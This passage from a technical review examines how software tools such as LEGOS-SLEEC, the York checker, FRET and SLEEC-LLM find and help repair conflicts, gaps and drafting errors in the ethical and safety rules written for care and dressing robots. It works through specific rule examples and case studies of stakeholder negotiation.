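Of the 16 confirmed issues in the medical systems, 5 are conflicts and 10 are insufficiencies, where the rules allow a harm that stakeholders had identified. The program was therefore mostly useful for finding missing rules, and what it could find depended on which harms the stakeholders had thought of. It reported no over-restrictive rules in ALMI, yet Calinescu and colleagues later used an ALMI fall rule that blocks calls for an unconscious person as an example of one. The two papers may have used different versions of the rules, but in either case the program would not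 report this problem if the team had not listed such calls among the robot's purposes.

All four spurious reports are insufficiencies too. Feng and colleagues attribute them to concerns that stakeholders had worded too generally. They also describe long discussions about some reports, for example over whether it is bad to let patients disconnect their health sensors. People might call this a gap in the rules or a patient's right, depending on whether they put safety or autonomy first. This disagreement about values came up during a check for missing rules, and the software had reported no conflict.

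### What a reported conflict looks like

When LEGOS-SLEEC finds a situation in which a rule's response is blocked, it adds that situation to the rules as a set of facts and runs the solver again. If no permitted trace contains the situation, the second run confirms the conflict and produces a proof. The program uses this proof to identify the clauses responsible, then shows stakeholders the situation, the rule that fails and the rules that block it.

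The program found 20 situational conflicts across the nine systems. Each involved two or three rules and depended on the values of two or three measures. Such conflicts are easy to overlook in a manual review because the reviewer has to choose the right rules and imagine the right circumstances. The stakeholders estimated that using the program instead of their manual review meeting would have saved them at least ten hours.

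One of the paper's sample reports concerns a patient who falls at the same moment as the robot calls support:

```
r3  when PatientFallen then ProvideCompanionship
    unless patientNotDeaf
r4  when CallSupport then not ProvideCompanionship
```

If the patient is deaf, r3 requires companionship and r4 forbids it. The rules conflict as they stand, but the conflict comes from their timing. Neither rule has a deadline, and the logic treats a missing time limit as zero, so both apply only at the instant they are triggered. A robot that comforted the patient at once and called support a moment later would obey both. Resolving the conflict doesn't require deciding whether comfort matters more than help.

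Feng and colleagues sort conflicts by logical type and do not record how many involve a disagreement about values, so the five situational conflicts in the medical systems are not necessarily ethical dilemmas.

### Experts who used different names

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested the York tool, which compares rules in pairs, on a different set of rules for a dressing robot. They recruited five experts, whose fields were psychology and ethics; law and ethics; ethics; moral psychology and law; and engineering. The experts wrote rules independently, then negotiated in further sessions. The researchers encouraged them to imagine capabilities a future version of the robot might have, so that the rules would test the language thoroughly.

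The experts produced 14 rules, of which only six fit the robot's actual capabilities. The researchers added seven synthetic rules to cover other parts of the language. The tool found three conflicts and six redundancies in the combined 21 rules, and the experts confirmed all nine. Because the researchers wrote a third of the rules, these results can't be used to estimate how often experts contradict each other.

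The conflicts arose largely because experts had used different names for the same capability. An invented example shows how this can happen:

```
W1  when CurtainOpenRqt then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds
    unless userUnderDressed
W2  when CurtainOpenRqt and userUndressed
    then not CurtainsOpened within 5 minutes
```

Both authors want the curtains closed while the user is undressed. But the software treats *userUnderDressed* and *userUndressed*, two names for this condition, as separate conditions. It therefore allows a case where the first is false and the second is true, in which W1 requires the robot to open the curtains and W2 forbids it. The conflict disappears once the authors agree on one name.

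When experts confirm a conflict like this, they confirm that the rules as written cannot all be obeyed. That is useful, because an engineer who built the robot from W1 and W2 might connect the two names to different sensors. But the problem is one of vocabulary, and the rule writers may agree completely about privacy. A simple test for a real disagreement is whether the conflict would remain if everyone used the same names and the robot could space out its actions. ALMI's original clash between a refusal of help and a smoke alarm passes this test, because the refusal forbids a call throughout the time that the alarm allows for one.

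Some mistakes in the rules produce no conflict at all. One of the dressing robot's rules reads:

```
Rule3  when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
       unless not assentToSupportCalls
       unless emergency
```

The experts said Rule3 was meant to respect autonomy and prevent harm, so they probably intended the robot to call someone in an emergency even if the user refuses. But the last exception that applies decides the outcome, and *unless emergency* specifies no response. As printed, the rule therefore does not require the robot to call anyone in an emergency. The curtain rule in the same set avoids this problem by repeating the required action after its final exception.

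A search for conflicts would not reveal the mistake in Rule3, because a rule that requires nothing cannot contradict another rule. LEGOS-SLEEC's insufficiency check could find it, but only if someone had listed "an emergency in which nobody calls for help" as a harm.

### Conflicts that separate names hide

Solvers can also miss a real conflict when related actions have different names. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one rule that mutes a device's notifications when its battery is low and another that sends the user a warning at the same moment. The muted device will not deliver the warning, but the solver treats *MuteNotifications* and *SendUserWarning* as unrelated symbols, so it allows both at once and finds no conflict.

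The researchers extended the rule language so that people can state such links. For example, one event can be a kind of another, always follow another, or never occur at the same time as another. Two measures can be opposites, or one can imply the other. DAISY's 45 events form 990 pairs and its 31 measures form 465. Few teams would check them all by hand, so the researchers asked GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, to propose the links.

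Their procedure has four steps:

1. The program gives the model the names, the grammar of the rule language, and a definition and example of each kind of link.
2. The model writes a justification for each possible link before it gives a verdict. In early trials, this order made contradictory answers less common. The researchers also tried asking for confidence scores, but these were artificial and changed from run to run.
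3. A filter removes answers that contradict each other. For instance, if the model claims both that one event is a kind of another and that it always happens earlier, the filter drops the first claim.
4. The stakeholders vote on each remaining link, and the program uses those that a majority accepts.

The model proposed 103 links for the same nine systems, and the stakeholders accepted 53. With the accepted links added, LEGOS-SLEEC found 13 new issues, all of which the stakeholders judged relevant. Six were vacuous conflicts and seven were redundancies.

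Most of the new issues were in medical systems. In DAISY, the stakeholders accepted 15 of 20 proposed links, which exposed five vacuous conflicts and four redundancies. In the Body Sensor Network, one accepted link exposed two redundancies. The five links added to ALMI exposed no new issues.

The first evaluation found no vacuous conflicts in any system, but a later one found five in DAISY. If the stakeholders were right about the links between names, five of DAISY's 26 rules could never be triggered without some rule being broken. Feng and colleagues had supported the first result by also running AutoCheck, an earlier tool from the same research groups, which found none either. But both tools treated all names as independent, so both would miss conflicts that depend on those links, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

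These conflicts may also concern timing more than values. To illustrate the method, the researchers take a DAISY rule that requires the robot to examine a patient's state when it meets a user. They suppose that the two events cannot happen at the same time. Since the rule has no deadline, the robot must do the examination at the moment of meeting, which the assumption rules out. They suggest allowing ten minutes.

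A missing time limit can also hide a conflict. Another DAISY rule forbids the robot to examine patients of a certain religion when it meets them, unless the user directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency. A separate rule requires an examination within 30 minutes unless the patient is stressed. These rules seem to set religious custom against clinical duty, but the program would have no conflict between them to report, because the ban, as printed, has no time limit and in this logic lasts only an instant. A robot could wait one minute, then examine the patient, and break neither rule. If the ban were written to last 30 minutes, the program would report a conflict.

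Nearly half of the links that the language model proposed for the nine systems were wrong, so the stakeholders' vote is essential. A wrong link that they accepted could create a false conflict or make a necessary rule look redundant. The number of true links the model missed is unknown. It proposed none for the dressing robot, which has the largest vocabulary of the nine systems, with 54 events and 42 measures. This is surprising because mismatched names caused most of the conflicts in the smaller set of dressing rules that Getir Yaman and colleagues studied.

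The researchers then tested their whole process on two more care systems. Tabiat is a smartphone app with sensors that tracks the symptoms of people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Casper is a robot that helps people with dementia at home. A philosopher worked with a psychologist in one group, while a lawyer and a doctor made up the second.

| How the group worked | System | Rules | Conflicts found | Redundancies found |
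|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set method, manual review | Tabiat | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided rule writing, manual review | Casper | 57 | 24 | 12 |
| Guided rule writing, automated checks | Tabiat | 28 | 0 after repair | 0 after repair |
| Guided rule writing, automated checks | Casper | 26 | 0 after repair | 0 after repair |

The guided method asks stakeholders to relate their principles to every capability of the system. The first group had no such guidance, and its 19 rules covered fewer capabilities, each with a separate response. The rules had no conflicts partly because they had little to do with one another, so finding no conflicts can mean that a team has left things out. The 57 rules for Casper covered much more, but the researchers considered them too many to validate by hand.

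The experiment had only two groups and two systems, so it cannot separate the effect of the method from the effects of the people and the application. The language model was less accurate here, with stakeholders accepting 64 of its 145 proposed links across the four sets of rules.

### Hazards turned into requirements

The studies described so far all come from York and Toronto and begin with stakeholders' principles. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), by a University of Manchester group, shares no authors with them and begins with possible accidents. It formalises requirements for a dressing robot using FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which translates structured English into logic.

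Their material came from an earlier safety analysis of robot-assisted dressing. One part of the analysis covered human errors that could occur at particular stages of the task or at any stage. Another covered what would happen if each of the robot's functions were left out, performed wrongly, performed too early or too late, or gave a wrong value. In a previous paper, three of the four authors and several colleagues had turned the resulting hazards into 146 requirements in ordinary English. For example, the hazard of the robot losing track of the user became a requirement that it stop moving immediately.

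Two researchers spent ten weeks translating these requirements, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the dressing robot. The expert and a FRET specialist checked every result. Some requirements contained several duties and had to be split, and others were duplicates, so the final set had 117 distinct requirements.

The group had to make vague words precise for the translation. A requirement to correct problems "in a timely manner" became a limit of 30 seconds, and detecting collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9. The expert chose such numbers based on experience with dressing experiments in the laboratory. Chakraborty and colleagues stress that FRET can expose a vague term but cannot determine the right number, and that a correctly written requirement can still be wrong.

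They then checked realisability, which asks whether some robot could meet all the requirements whatever its environment did. FRET divided the requirements into groups that share terms and passed each group to a solver called Kind 2. The check revealed one cluster of conflicts:

| Requirement | Situation | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| C02_a | A command is ambiguous or risky | Confirm the command immediately |
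| S02 | A spoken command is incomplete | Use several channels of communication before confirming |
| S03_b | Background noise drowns out speech | Use several channels of communication before confirming |

If a user gives an ambiguous command in a noisy room, C02_a requires the robot to confirm it immediately, while S03_b requires the robot to do something else first. S02 creates the same conflict when the command is incomplete. All three requirements aim to prevent the robot from acting on a misunderstanding, so they again conflict over the order of actions.

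Chakraborty and colleagues propose changing C02_a so that the robot must use several channels before it confirms an ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check after this change but do not report whether it removed the conflicts. The new version only requires the robot to use several channels before confirming a command, so a robot that never confirmed any command would comply. Unless another requirement covers this, the change removes the duty to confirm ambiguous commands, which was the purpose of C02_a.

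Much of the rest of the check was inconclusive. Among the safety requirements, Kind 2 crashed on one group and ran out of time on two others. Four more groups were unrealisable because of violations at the first moment, and similar failures appeared in three other categories. The researchers attribute these failures to missing assumptions about the robot's starting state. Only two categories passed without any problem, and one of them contained a single requirement.

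The check also ignores probabilities. It treats a requirement to succeed with a probability above 0.9 as a requirement to succeed every time, which can make a rule set look harder to satisfy than it is.

Starting from hazards makes it possible to trace each requirement to a specific way someone might get hurt, but it can only yield requirements about the hazards the analysts looked for. Here, those hazards arose from the user's behaviour, sensing, the garment, the workspace, communication and physical force. These categories do not cover privacy or dignity, which the York and Toronto stakeholders considered from the beginning.

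### How the checks scale

LEGOS-SLEEC took less than a minute for each of the nine systems on an ordinary laptop, so a team could rerun it after every change to its rules. Run time had no obvious relation to the size of the rule set. For example, the tool was fastest on the dressing robot, which has the most exceptions, and slowest on the Body Sensor Network, which has very few. The largest set had 39 rules, so run times for sets with hundreds are hard to predict from these results.

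Feng and colleagues took steps to keep the calculation from growing too quickly. Translating exceptions into ordinary conditions lengthens a rule only in proportion to its original length. The search for situational conflicts could grow much faster, because whether one duty is blocked can depend on whether another is forced, which can depend on a third. Writing out all these dependencies in advance would make the formula grow exponentially with the number of duties, so the solver expands them only when needed.

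The York tool's work grows with the number of pairs. A set of *n* rules has

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs, which comes to 210 for the 21 dressing rules and 741 for a set as large as ALMI's. Doubling the number of rules therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs, although the tool can skip some of them.

Long deadlines are a greater problem for this method. The model that Getir Yaman and colleagues use counts in seconds, so a ten-minute deadline takes 600 steps. If two rules with such deadlines can start at different times, there are up to 600 × 600 = 360,000 combinations of time remaining, before counting differences in the measures. Counting in minutes would reduce this to 100, but the model could then no longer represent a 30-second deadline. In LEGOS-SLEEC, a deadline is a number in an inequality, so a longer deadline does not make the formula larger.

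Getir Yaman and colleagues warn that the number of states can explode and that FDR is not optimised for models with time. Their scaling tests used a six-hour timeout. A check that runs out of time, as Kind 2 did on some groups, has neither found a conflict nor ruled one out. A report on a medical rule set should list these unfinished checks separately from the ones that passed.

### No list of true conflicts

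In the nine-case evaluation, LEGOS-SLEEC reported 20 issues for the medical systems, and the stakeholders confirmed 16 of them, including all five conflicts. This suggests its reports are worth reading. The evaluation could not measure how many problems the tool missed, because nobody had an independent list of the problems in these rules.

The first evaluation of DAISY's rules confirmed seven issues, and the later study with the language model confirmed nine more, so the first check found at most 7 of 16 problems. There could be others that depend on links nobody has proposed. A better test would be for outsiders to plant known conflicts in a medical rule set and count how many the program finds. Feng and colleagues leave a controlled study of their tool to future work.

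The evidence is also limited because, in both LEGOS-SLEEC studies, the people who judged whether an issue was relevant had written the rules themselves. They knew best what they had meant, but they were also likely to share the assumptions behind any mistake. An outside clinician reading Rule3 might ask why an emergency cancels the duty to call for help, while the people who wrote it might read it as they had intended.

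None of the eight stakeholders in the nine-case evaluation took part as a patient or a carer, even though they debated whether patients should be able to disconnect their sensors. The evaluations measured only defects in rules and the time it took to find them. None compared robots built from checked rules with robots built from unchecked ones, so there is no evidence yet on whether the checks lead to fewer missed falls or fewer unwanted calls.

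## How people repair the conflicts that are found

After software reports a conflict, people have to decide which rule gives way. Usually several changes would make the rules consistent, and the check passes after any of them. But they can have very different effects on the people the rules protect. The clash between ALMI's smoke-alarm rule and its ban on calling for help after a refusal could, for example, have any of these repairs:

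| Repair | Applied to this clash | Effect on the user's right to refuse help |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a rule | Drop the ban on calling | A refusal no longer stops the robot from calling |
| Add a defeater | Lift the ban while a smoke alarm is active | A refusal counts except during an alarm |
| Change a deadline | Shorten the ban from four minutes to one | A refusal counts for less time after every fall |
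| Add a capability | Let the robot tell burnt toast from a fire | A refusal counts more often, but the robot observes more of the home |
| Set a priority | Rank fire safety above consent in all rules | Consent loses whenever the two meet, even in a false alarm |
| Abandon the system | Do not build the robot | Nobody gets an unwanted call, or any help |

Calinescu and colleagues suggest changing the deadline. This reduces protection for everyone who falls and refuses help, including the great majority whose homes are not on fire, even though it looks like the most technical of the six repairs. A defeater would affect only those whose smoke alarm is sounding.

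Calinescu and colleagues give three grounds for abandoning a system: stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements, a capability the rules require is infeasible or too expensive, or the system is no longer useful once the team has removed its objectionable capabilities. None of the case studies described here ended this way.

### Two hours with the experts

Getir Yaman and colleagues took the conflicts and redundancies in their dressing-robot rules back to the experts in a session of about two hours. They presented the rules in pairs, asking first whether the experts understood the problem and then how they would repair it. The experts could remove a rule, modify it, combine it with another or leave it alone.

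All three conflicts were resolved by deleting a rule and tidying up the names. The six redundancies were resolved by deleting three rules and revising one defeater. The set shrank from 21 rules to 16. Deletion was reasonable here because most of the conflicts came from experts who had written the same rule in different words, so the remaining rule still protected the value. In a real disagreement, deleting one of the two rules would override one side's view.

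The experts found it helpful to look at two rules at a time, because a large set can be overwhelming. This is a practical advantage of the pairwise method, even though it misses conflicts among three rules. The experts also asked for better explanations of what caused each conflict.

A later check of the robot's design led to a more serious repair. One rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt after the robot abandons dressing, and forbids the robot to call support during those two minutes. The design engineer had required the robot to call support within one minute if the user falls and consents to the call. If a user falls and consents, and the robot then abandons dressing, it cannot follow both rules. A domain expert agreed that the one-minute deadline was too strict, and the repair was to relax it.

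Someone who has fallen and wants help may therefore have to wait while the robot allows time for another attempt at dressing. The robot's fall rule, as printed, sets a one-minute limit, so the experts would have to relax that rule too. Adding an exception for falls to the two-minute rule would have removed the clash without delaying the call.

### Repairs suggested by a language model

A tool called SLEEC-LLM tries to provide the explanations that these experts wanted. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, describe how it turns the output of the York checker into ordinary English. Their example has these two rules:

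```
F1  when DetectUserFallen then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
    unless emergencyLevel>L4 then CallEmergencySupport
F2  when DetectUserFallen and emergencyLevel<L2
    then not CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

After a minor fall, F1 requires a call and F2 forbids one. The checker reports this conflict as a fall, two readings of the emergency level and a series of clock ticks, which means little to a lawyer or a nurse.

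SLEEC-LLM sends a large language model the rules, their formal translation, the checker's trace and a description of the system. The model has to fill in a template. It names the two rules, describes a scenario in which they clash, and classifies the problem as a deadlock (nothing more can happen), a divergence or a naming issue. It then makes two suggestions for adding, combining, removing or modifying rules, and justifies each one.

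The published part of the template has no place to record the value behind a rule, and none of its three categories covers disagreements about values. This matters for conflicts like the one between F1 and F2, which can be repaired in different ways. Deleting F2 favours safety, because the robot then calls for help after every fall. Limiting F1 to more serious falls favours privacy and independence, because the robot then leaves people alone after minor ones. A language model could write a convincing justification for either repair.

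Kleijwegt and colleagues tested the tool with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, but do not report how many people took part. They planted faults in the rules for ALMI and for ASPEN, a forest-monitoring drone, and gave participants 25 minutes for each task. One group started with ALMI's rules and the other with ASPEN's, both using the language model. The groups then swapped systems and worked without the model.

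| Task | Faults repaired | Time | Submissions to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, with the language model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| ALMI, by hand | 2 of 4 | Ran out at 25 minutes | 6 |
| ASPEN, with the language model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| ASPEN, by hand | 2 of 4 | Ran out at 25 minutes | 8 |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report that the tool reduced both the time and the number of submissions by 63%. These are averages per repaired fault. For time, the calculation is:

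by hand: 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5 minutes per fault

with the model: (12.5 ÷ 4 + 25 ÷ 4) ÷ 2 ≈ 4.7 minutes per fault

The total number of submissions fell by much less, from 6 to 4 and from 8 to 6.

The tool probably helps people fix rules faster, since both groups did twice as well with it. But there were only two groups, and both used the language model first. They may have been tired by the time they worked by hand, but they had also had more practice by then, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

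A more important limitation is that the study measured only whether the rules became free of conflicts, which a participant could achieve by deleting every rule that protects privacy. Nobody checked whether the repaired rules still did what their writers wanted, and the participants had no intentions of their own to defend because the researchers had planted the faults. Participants said that the tool increased their confidence, although some of its suggestions contained syntax errors. The checker will catch those errors but not a well-written suggestion that implicitly settles a question about values, and more confident users may be less likely to notice one themselves.

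The study did not test whether people accept suggestions that remove a conflict by removing the protection a rule was meant to provide. A follow-up could record what each rule is meant to protect, include some suggestions of this kind, and count how often people accept them.

### A repair that removed a duty

The University of Toronto collection publishes ALMI's rules together with the stakeholders' corrections, so anyone can inspect the repairs. One of them concerns a version of the fall rule that has no deadlines. Three new rules replace it:

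| New rule | Situation | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| R3b | A person is on the floor | Ask about calling for help |
| R3bb | The robot asks and the person does not assent | Refrain from calling the emergency services |
| R3bbb | The robot asks and the person does not assent | Refrain from informing the caregiver |

The stakeholders made two changes that strengthened the person's autonomy. They added a capability, *AskCallHelp*, so that the robot has to ask the person before it does anything else, and they extended the person's refusal to cover informing the caregiver.

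But the repair also removed the duty to call. If the person on the floor says "yes, please call someone", the robot can do nothing and still comply with the whole set of rules. None of the new rules requires it to call, and the only other rules that require an emergency call concern smoke alarms.

The team had listed calling for help after a fall as one of the robot's purposes, but the purpose check only confirms that the robot is allowed to call. They had also listed a harm in which someone is on the floor at high risk and the robot doesn't call, but they deleted it as spurious. This made sense under the old rule, when the harm could occur only after a refusal. Under the new rules it can also occur after the person agrees, which the deleted check might have revealed.

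The repair also creates a new conflict, which can be worked out by hand. Another ALMI rule requires the robot to inform the caregiver if it checks when the user last ate and finds that too much time has passed. Suppose the robot makes this check just as it asks a fallen user about calling for help, and the user refuses. The meal rule then requires the robot to inform the caregiver, but R3bbb forbids it. The conflict lasts only an instant because neither rule has a time limit, and rerunning the checker should find it. A team that repairs a rule therefore needs to rerun every check, with every harm still on the list.

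### When a patient narrows consent

The most detailed published negotiation over a medical conflict concerns the Body Sensor Network. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) extended LEGOS-SLEEC so that engineers can start from goals. These goals can be functional (such as monitoring vital signs), normative (such as obtaining consent), or about how the system should adapt when something changes. Engineers break each goal into tasks, and the software translates the tasks into rules. The goals are meant to show which value each rule serves.

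In their case study, a patient who had agreed to full monitoring switches to partial monitoring while the system is tracking vital signs outdoors. The new consent no longer covers the outdoor tracking, but stopping it would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient. LEGOS-SLEEC reported a situational conflict between these rules:

```
RuleT6_Obstacle  when AchievedApplyConsentPartialTrackingProtocol
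                 then not PursuingTrackVitalsOutdoors
RuleT6_2         when StartTrackVitalsOutdoors
                 then PursuingTrackVitalsOutdoors within 300 seconds
```

The first rule forbids outdoor tracking once the system has applied the narrower consent. The second requires tracking to be under way within five minutes of its start.

The formal conflict covers fewer situations than the conflict people see in the rules. The ban in the first rule has no time limit, so in the logic of LEGOS-SLEEC it lasts only an instant. Read literally, the rules conflict only if the new consent takes effect at the very end of the five minutes, before tracking has started. If tracking has already been running for an hour, neither rule requires it to stop. The tool pointed to a real problem, but people had to work out what it was.

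Two experts in requirements engineering and the engineer responsible for the system then negotiated a repair. They had the diagram of goals and the tool's diagnosis. The engineer explained that switching off the physical sensors would compromise the system's integrity and undermine its main function, so the group ruled out halting the monitoring.

Silva Junior and colleagues describe three possible compromises. The system could remove the patient's identity from the data, stop sending data to the central hub, or keep collecting data for the sake of stability but suspend their use. The group agreed that, for patients who have switched to partial monitoring, the system would anonymise the data and change how it transmits them. After agreeing on these safeguards, they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking and generated a new set of rules.

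This arguably honours the patient's decision. A patient may narrow consent because they don't want other people to know where they have been or how their heart is doing, and anonymisation could address that worry. If the changed transmission means that no data reach the hub, the patient gains a good deal of privacy and the sensors keep working.

The case study states its consent goal as "Restrict monitoring to patient-authorized vital signs only", but after the repair the system still takes outdoor measurements that the patient no longer authorises. The repair replaces a requirement not to collect the data with a requirement to handle them more carefully, which does not help a patient who simply does not want to be measured on a walk.

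Anonymisation also fits poorly with the purpose of the system. To send help in an emergency, some part of the system must be able to link readings to the patient, so the data are not fully anonymous. Without that link, the monitoring can no longer protect the patient, which is the main reason for continuing it. If the sensors cannot be switched off, suspending the use of the data would come closer to what the patient asked for. Another option is to add a capability, such as sensors that patients can switch off themselves. The system's engineer said this was impossible, but nobody at the negotiation represented a patient, who might have challenged that claim.

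Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard" ethics, such as safety, which is non-negotiable, from "soft" ethics, such as autonomy and privacy, which can be traded off. This distinction decides much of the outcome in advance because it makes the patient's side of the conflict negotiable. It is also hard to reconcile with their description of the consent goal, which lists healthcare and data-protection regulations among its sources, because the law may not allow consent to be negotiated.

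The formal version of the goal has a similar weakness:

∀*s* ∈ Sensors : (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ *s* ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(*s*)

Under this formula, if the patient has given full consent, the system does not monitor with any unauthorised sensor. The patient needs this protection when consent is only partial, but the condition is then false and the formula restricts nothing. The system could therefore use unauthorised sensors unless another goal covers partial consent.

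The repaired rules can pass a conflict check because the restriction that caused the conflict has been deleted. To avoid losing a protection this way, the team can record what a rule prevented as a harm before deleting it. In this case, the harm is outdoor tracking after the patient has narrowed consent. The insufficiency check would then report that the new rules allow it. The team might still accept the harm, but they would have to do so openly.

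### Settling a refusal in advance

Another approach is to decide, before writing the rules, how a conflict of values should be resolved. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, do this for a hypothetical care robot whose user refuses medicine. Human stakeholders make the moral choice beforehand, and the robot carries it out rather than working out a solution with the user. The paper leaves the conversation with the user to other research.

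The method uses a decision ladder, a diagram that psychologists developed to describe how people make decisions at work. The left side goes up from an alert, through the available information, to a diagnosis of the situation. At the top, the decision-maker compares options with goals. The right side goes down from the chosen option to the tasks that carry it out. The robot can handle the lower steps, such as noticing that a dose is due. Townsend and colleagues reserve the top for people because it requires understanding consequences and context.

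An ordinary ladder has one way down. Theirs has two, one for preventing harm and one for respecting autonomy, and the choice depends on whether the medicine is critical. Insulin is critical for a person with diabetes, but a vitamin tablet is not. Adding exceptions for urgency and for repeated refusals produces four ways down. Townsend and colleagues state the results first in words and then in the SLEEC rule language, and the two versions differ:

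| Refused medicine | Rule in words | Rule in the formal language |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Give it and call support immediately | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical, moderate urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical, low urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within 2 hours |
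| Not critical | Do not give it; count the refusal | Count the refusal |
| Not critical, tenth refusal | Call support and reset the count | Call support and reset the count |

The difference for moderate urgency comes from a single symbol, the "<" in *urgency<medium*, which limits the exception to low urgency. A user who refuses a moderately urgent medicine should have two hours to reconsider, but the formal rule requires the robot to give it within a minute. For low urgency, "within 2 hours" allows the robot to act at once. The decision ladder allows this too, so the problem there may be the wording.

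The difference for non-critical medicine matters most for autonomy. The formal rule requires the robot to count the refusal but doesn't forbid it from giving the medicine, so a robot that recorded the refusal and gave the vitamin anyway would comply. A search for conflicts would not find this mistake, just as it would not find the one in the dressing robot's Rule3.

The rule for critical medicine raises a different concern because it has the robot give medicine to a person who has refused it. It is doubtful that the law would allow this, at least for an adult who understands the decision. The formal rule also prevents a milder response, since it combines giving the medicine and calling support in one event, *AdministerMedicationAndCallSupport*. This may be a side effect of the language, which does not allow two events in one response, as the experts in the dressing-robot study had noticed.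 With two separate rules, the stakeholders could require the robot to call support without requiring it to overrule the patient.

Townsend and colleagues do not claim that their choices are correct. They suggest that stakeholders use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing rules as if they did not know whether they would be the patient, the carer or the manufacturer. No stakeholders have yet tried this with the paper's ladders. They propose interviews with experts as future work. So far, the paper offers a way to record decisions and one worked example, but no evidence about whether it helps people make better decisions.

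### Who takes part

No patient or carer resolved a conflict in any of these studies. Ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers repaired the dressing robot's rules. Experts in law, ethics and psychology tested the language-model tool, and three technical specialists negotiated over the Body Sensor Network. Silva Junior and colleagues themselves write that resolving a withdrawal of consent requires both technical and non-technical stakeholders.

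Potential users and carers helped to define ALMI's tasks, but they did not choose between the repairs to its rules. Townsend and colleagues include patients among the people who could set priorities, but they list the stakeholders for the medicine example as doctors, nurses and carers.

The earlier rules for the Body Sensor Network show how this can affect a rule's content. The Normative Requirements Repository's *BSN (Body Sensor Network)*, an entry in the Toronto collection, lists four authors: two engineers and two specialists in moral psychology, one of whom also works in law. One of its rules, written by an engineer who is also a safety analyst, covers sleeping patients. It requires the network to keep tracking vital signs despite any discomfort, unless the responsible caregiver removes the device. The rule doesn't mention patients who wake up and want to take the device off, a case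 that someone who had slept in one might have thought of.

Adding a patient to the panel would help, but patients also differ from one another. In a study with 396 participants, Kayal and Brinkman looked at conflicts over location sharing on social media and found that knowing people's values significantly improved a system's predictions of how they would want a conflict resolved. If the same is true of medical monitoring, no single repair will suit every patient who narrows consent. Some will be content with anonymised data, while others will want the sensors off. A rule could accommodate both if patients were asked which they prefer and their answers were stored as a measure that the system can read.

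## Tests of robot designs and running systems

A preference stored as a measure protects a patient only if the robot reads it and acts on it. Conflict checks can't show whether the robot will do so, because they cover only the rules, not the robot's software. Engineers therefore need separate tests of the robot's design and of the finished machine.

### Checking a design against a rule

Getir Yaman and colleagues check designs written in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software. A RoboChart state machine shows the modes a robot can be in, such as idle or dressing, and the events, conditions and time limits that move it from one mode to another. Software translates the diagram into tock-CSP, which the York tool also uses for rules, so the FDR model checker can compare the design with the rules.

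A design *D* conforms to a rule *r* if the rule allows everything that the design can do:

∀*t* ∈ traces(*D*) ∃*u* ∈ traces(*r*) : *t* ↾ *E*(*r*) = *u* ↾ *E*(*r*)

Here *t* ↾ *E*(*r*) is the trace *t* with only the events that the rule mentions and the clock ticks, which are needed to check deadlines. The two traces must also record the same values for the rule's measures at each remaining event.

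This definition leaves the robot free to do anything the rule does not mention, such as cooking. But an earlier version of the paper by Getir Yaman and colleagues specifies that a conforming design must read every measure the rule reads. A robot that calls for help without finding out whether the user assents therefore fails ALMI's fall rule, even if the user would have said yes. The robot's engineers can decide how it obtains the value. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a rule about temperature does not require a thermometer on the robot if it can get the reading elsewhere.

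The tool checks one rule at a time, and only rules whose events appear in the design. A robot with no fall detector cannot fail a rule about falls, because nothing triggers the rule. Only 5 of the 16 rules that remained after the experts' repairs were relevant to the dressing robot's design. Anyone who reports that a robot "passed all its rules" should therefore also state how many rules the team left out.

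### A robot that finishes its task first

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the method with a candidate design for ALMI in which the engineers accidentally gave the robot's current task priority over emergencies. They check it against the original fall rule, R3, which requires a call within four minutes of a fall unless the user refuses. The tool finds this run, in which each clock tick is one minute:

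| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A meal falls due, the user is not busy, and the robot announces the meal |
| 1 | The robot starts to fetch ingredients, and the user falls |
| 4 | The robot abandons the fetching |
| 6 | The robot establishes that the user assents, and calls for help |

Without the events that R3 does not mention, the run consists of a fall, five ticks and a call. R3 allows at most four ticks between the fall and the call, so the design does not conform. The user wanted help and the rules required it, but the robot was busy with the pasta. The failure did not involve a conflict between rules.

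In this run, the robot kept fetching for three minutes after the fall, then took another two minutes to make the call. With the same two-minute delay before calling, a robot that kept fetching for only two minutes after the fall would call exactly at the deadline and pass the check. Stakeholders who find that unacceptable would need to shorten the deadline in the rule, because the check tests only the deadline they wrote.

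### A deadline from outside the rules

A conformance check also found the conflict that led a domain expert to relax the dressing robot's one-minute deadline for calling support. The robot's design has two state machines that run in parallel. One handles dressing, including the two-minute wait after an abandoned attempt. The other handles requests to open the curtains and responds to falls, where the engineer's one-minute deadline for calling support applies.

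The design satisfied four of the five relevant rules and failed this one:

```
Rule4  when DressingAbandoned then {RetryAgreed within 2 minutes
       otherwise {SupportCalled unless not assentToSupportCalls}}
```

In the run that FDR returned, the user falls, dressing starts, the user assents to a call, the robot begins to call support, and then the robot abandons dressing. The call is now due within 60 seconds, but under the York method's interpretation, Rule4 forbids it for two minutes.

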